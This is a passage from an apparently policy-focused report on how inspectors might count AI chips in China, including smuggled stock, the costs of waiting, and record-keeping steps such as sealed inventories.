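| No records | 0% | about 200 | A new law, an amnesty and a search |
| Private records | 90% | about 55 | An agency has to admit that it has them |
| Scattered records | 60% | about 100 | Someone senior has to make the agencies share, and clerks have to remove duplicates |

With 200 teams instead of 50, the first case would also take about 50 days, so a count would be affordable even with no records. The lack of records would mostly mean more wasted visits and less confidence in the result, since the power screen misses some sites.

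Private records save the most time but are awkward to reveal. If China produced a nearly perfect list within a week of signing an agreement, other governments would want to know how long it had existed and who had denied knowing about it. Scattered records are slower to compile but easier to explain, and they give inspectors several independent sources to compare instead of a single secret list.

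### Whether to wait

One clear advantage of waiting is that smuggled chips become a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 33% of the 2 million total at the end of 2025. If the total doubled every year for two years and smuggling stopped, those chips would be about 8% of 8 million. Smuggling continued in 2025, so the table adds two other cases, one in which another 480,000 are smuggled each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and one in which the smuggled stock also doubles every year.

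| | End of 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in China (H100-equivalents) | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million |
| Smuggled, if smuggling stops | 660,000 (33%) | 660,000 (17%) | 660,000 (8%) |
| Smuggled, with 480,000 more each year | 660,000 (33%) | 1.1 million (29%) | 1.6 million (20%) |
| Smuggled, if the stock doubles yearly | 660,000 (33%) | 1.3 million (33%) | 2.6 million (33%) |

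The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects slower growth. It forecasts that, if trends from before the November rule continue, Chinese companies will have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later. Excluding the chips they rent abroad, the figures are 3.6 million and 6 million. IFP also estimates that smuggled chips provide about 22% of the computing power available to Chinese companies. If that share holds at the end of 2026, smuggled chips would amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 28% of the computing power inside China, a share only slightly lower than a year earlier.

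The old chips also fail slowly. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, fewer than 1% would fail in two years. Hard use raises the rate. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, the yearly failure rate would have been about 9%, and about 83% of the chips would still be working after two years.

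A falling share of uncounted chips also helps only with some kinds of cap. If the cap is on national holdings, missing 8% of the chips is plainly better than missing 33%. But a violator of a cap on training needs a certain number of chips, and 660,000 uncounted ones are as useful in a country with 8 million as in a country with 2 million.

The evidence disappears over time. Each resale adds an owner and makes the earlier ones harder to trace, brokers close their companies, and technicians change jobs. Chinese customs can generally audit an importer's papers for three years after releasing the goods, and online marketplaces have to keep transaction records for at least three years. For servers that arrived in early 2024, both periods end in early 2027.

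Delay therefore seems to hurt more than it helps, unless smuggling nearly stops and the eventual cap is on holdings. The November rules may reduce smuggling, but Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. At the factory price, $11 billion would buy about 20,000 B300 servers, or roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents. The real number is lower because some of that trade must have been in ordinary servers.

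### Steps China could take without publishing anything

A government that fears leaks doesn't have to choose between a full list of names and nothing. It could do all of these now, at little cost:

- **Order people to keep their records.** Data centers, brokers, marketplaces and repair shops would hold on to sales papers and serial numbers for ten years. No central list would exist for anyone to steal.
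- **Collect sealed inventories.** Each operator would write down its chips and give the government only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. The operator could later reveal the file and prove that it hadn't written it the day before. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the list was complete. Operators would also have to add some random text, or an outsider could guess the contents of a short list and test the guess.
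- **Improve the national survey.** The industry ministry already asks for the number of chips and the share made in China. It could ask for totals by model and extend the survey to universities.
- **Try a full count in one city.** Officials could compare declarations, invoices, power data and inspections in a place like Xiamen, and learn how many servers each method misses. All the error rates above are guesses, and a trial would replace them with measurements.
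- **Record chips that have to move.** When regulators order a data center to remove foreign chips, they could require a note of each serial number and buyer.
- **Let the military count its own.** It could keep the details and give the top leadership a single total.

The order to keep records is the most urgent of these, because officials can redo a bad survey next year but can't recover invoices that a broker has thrown away.
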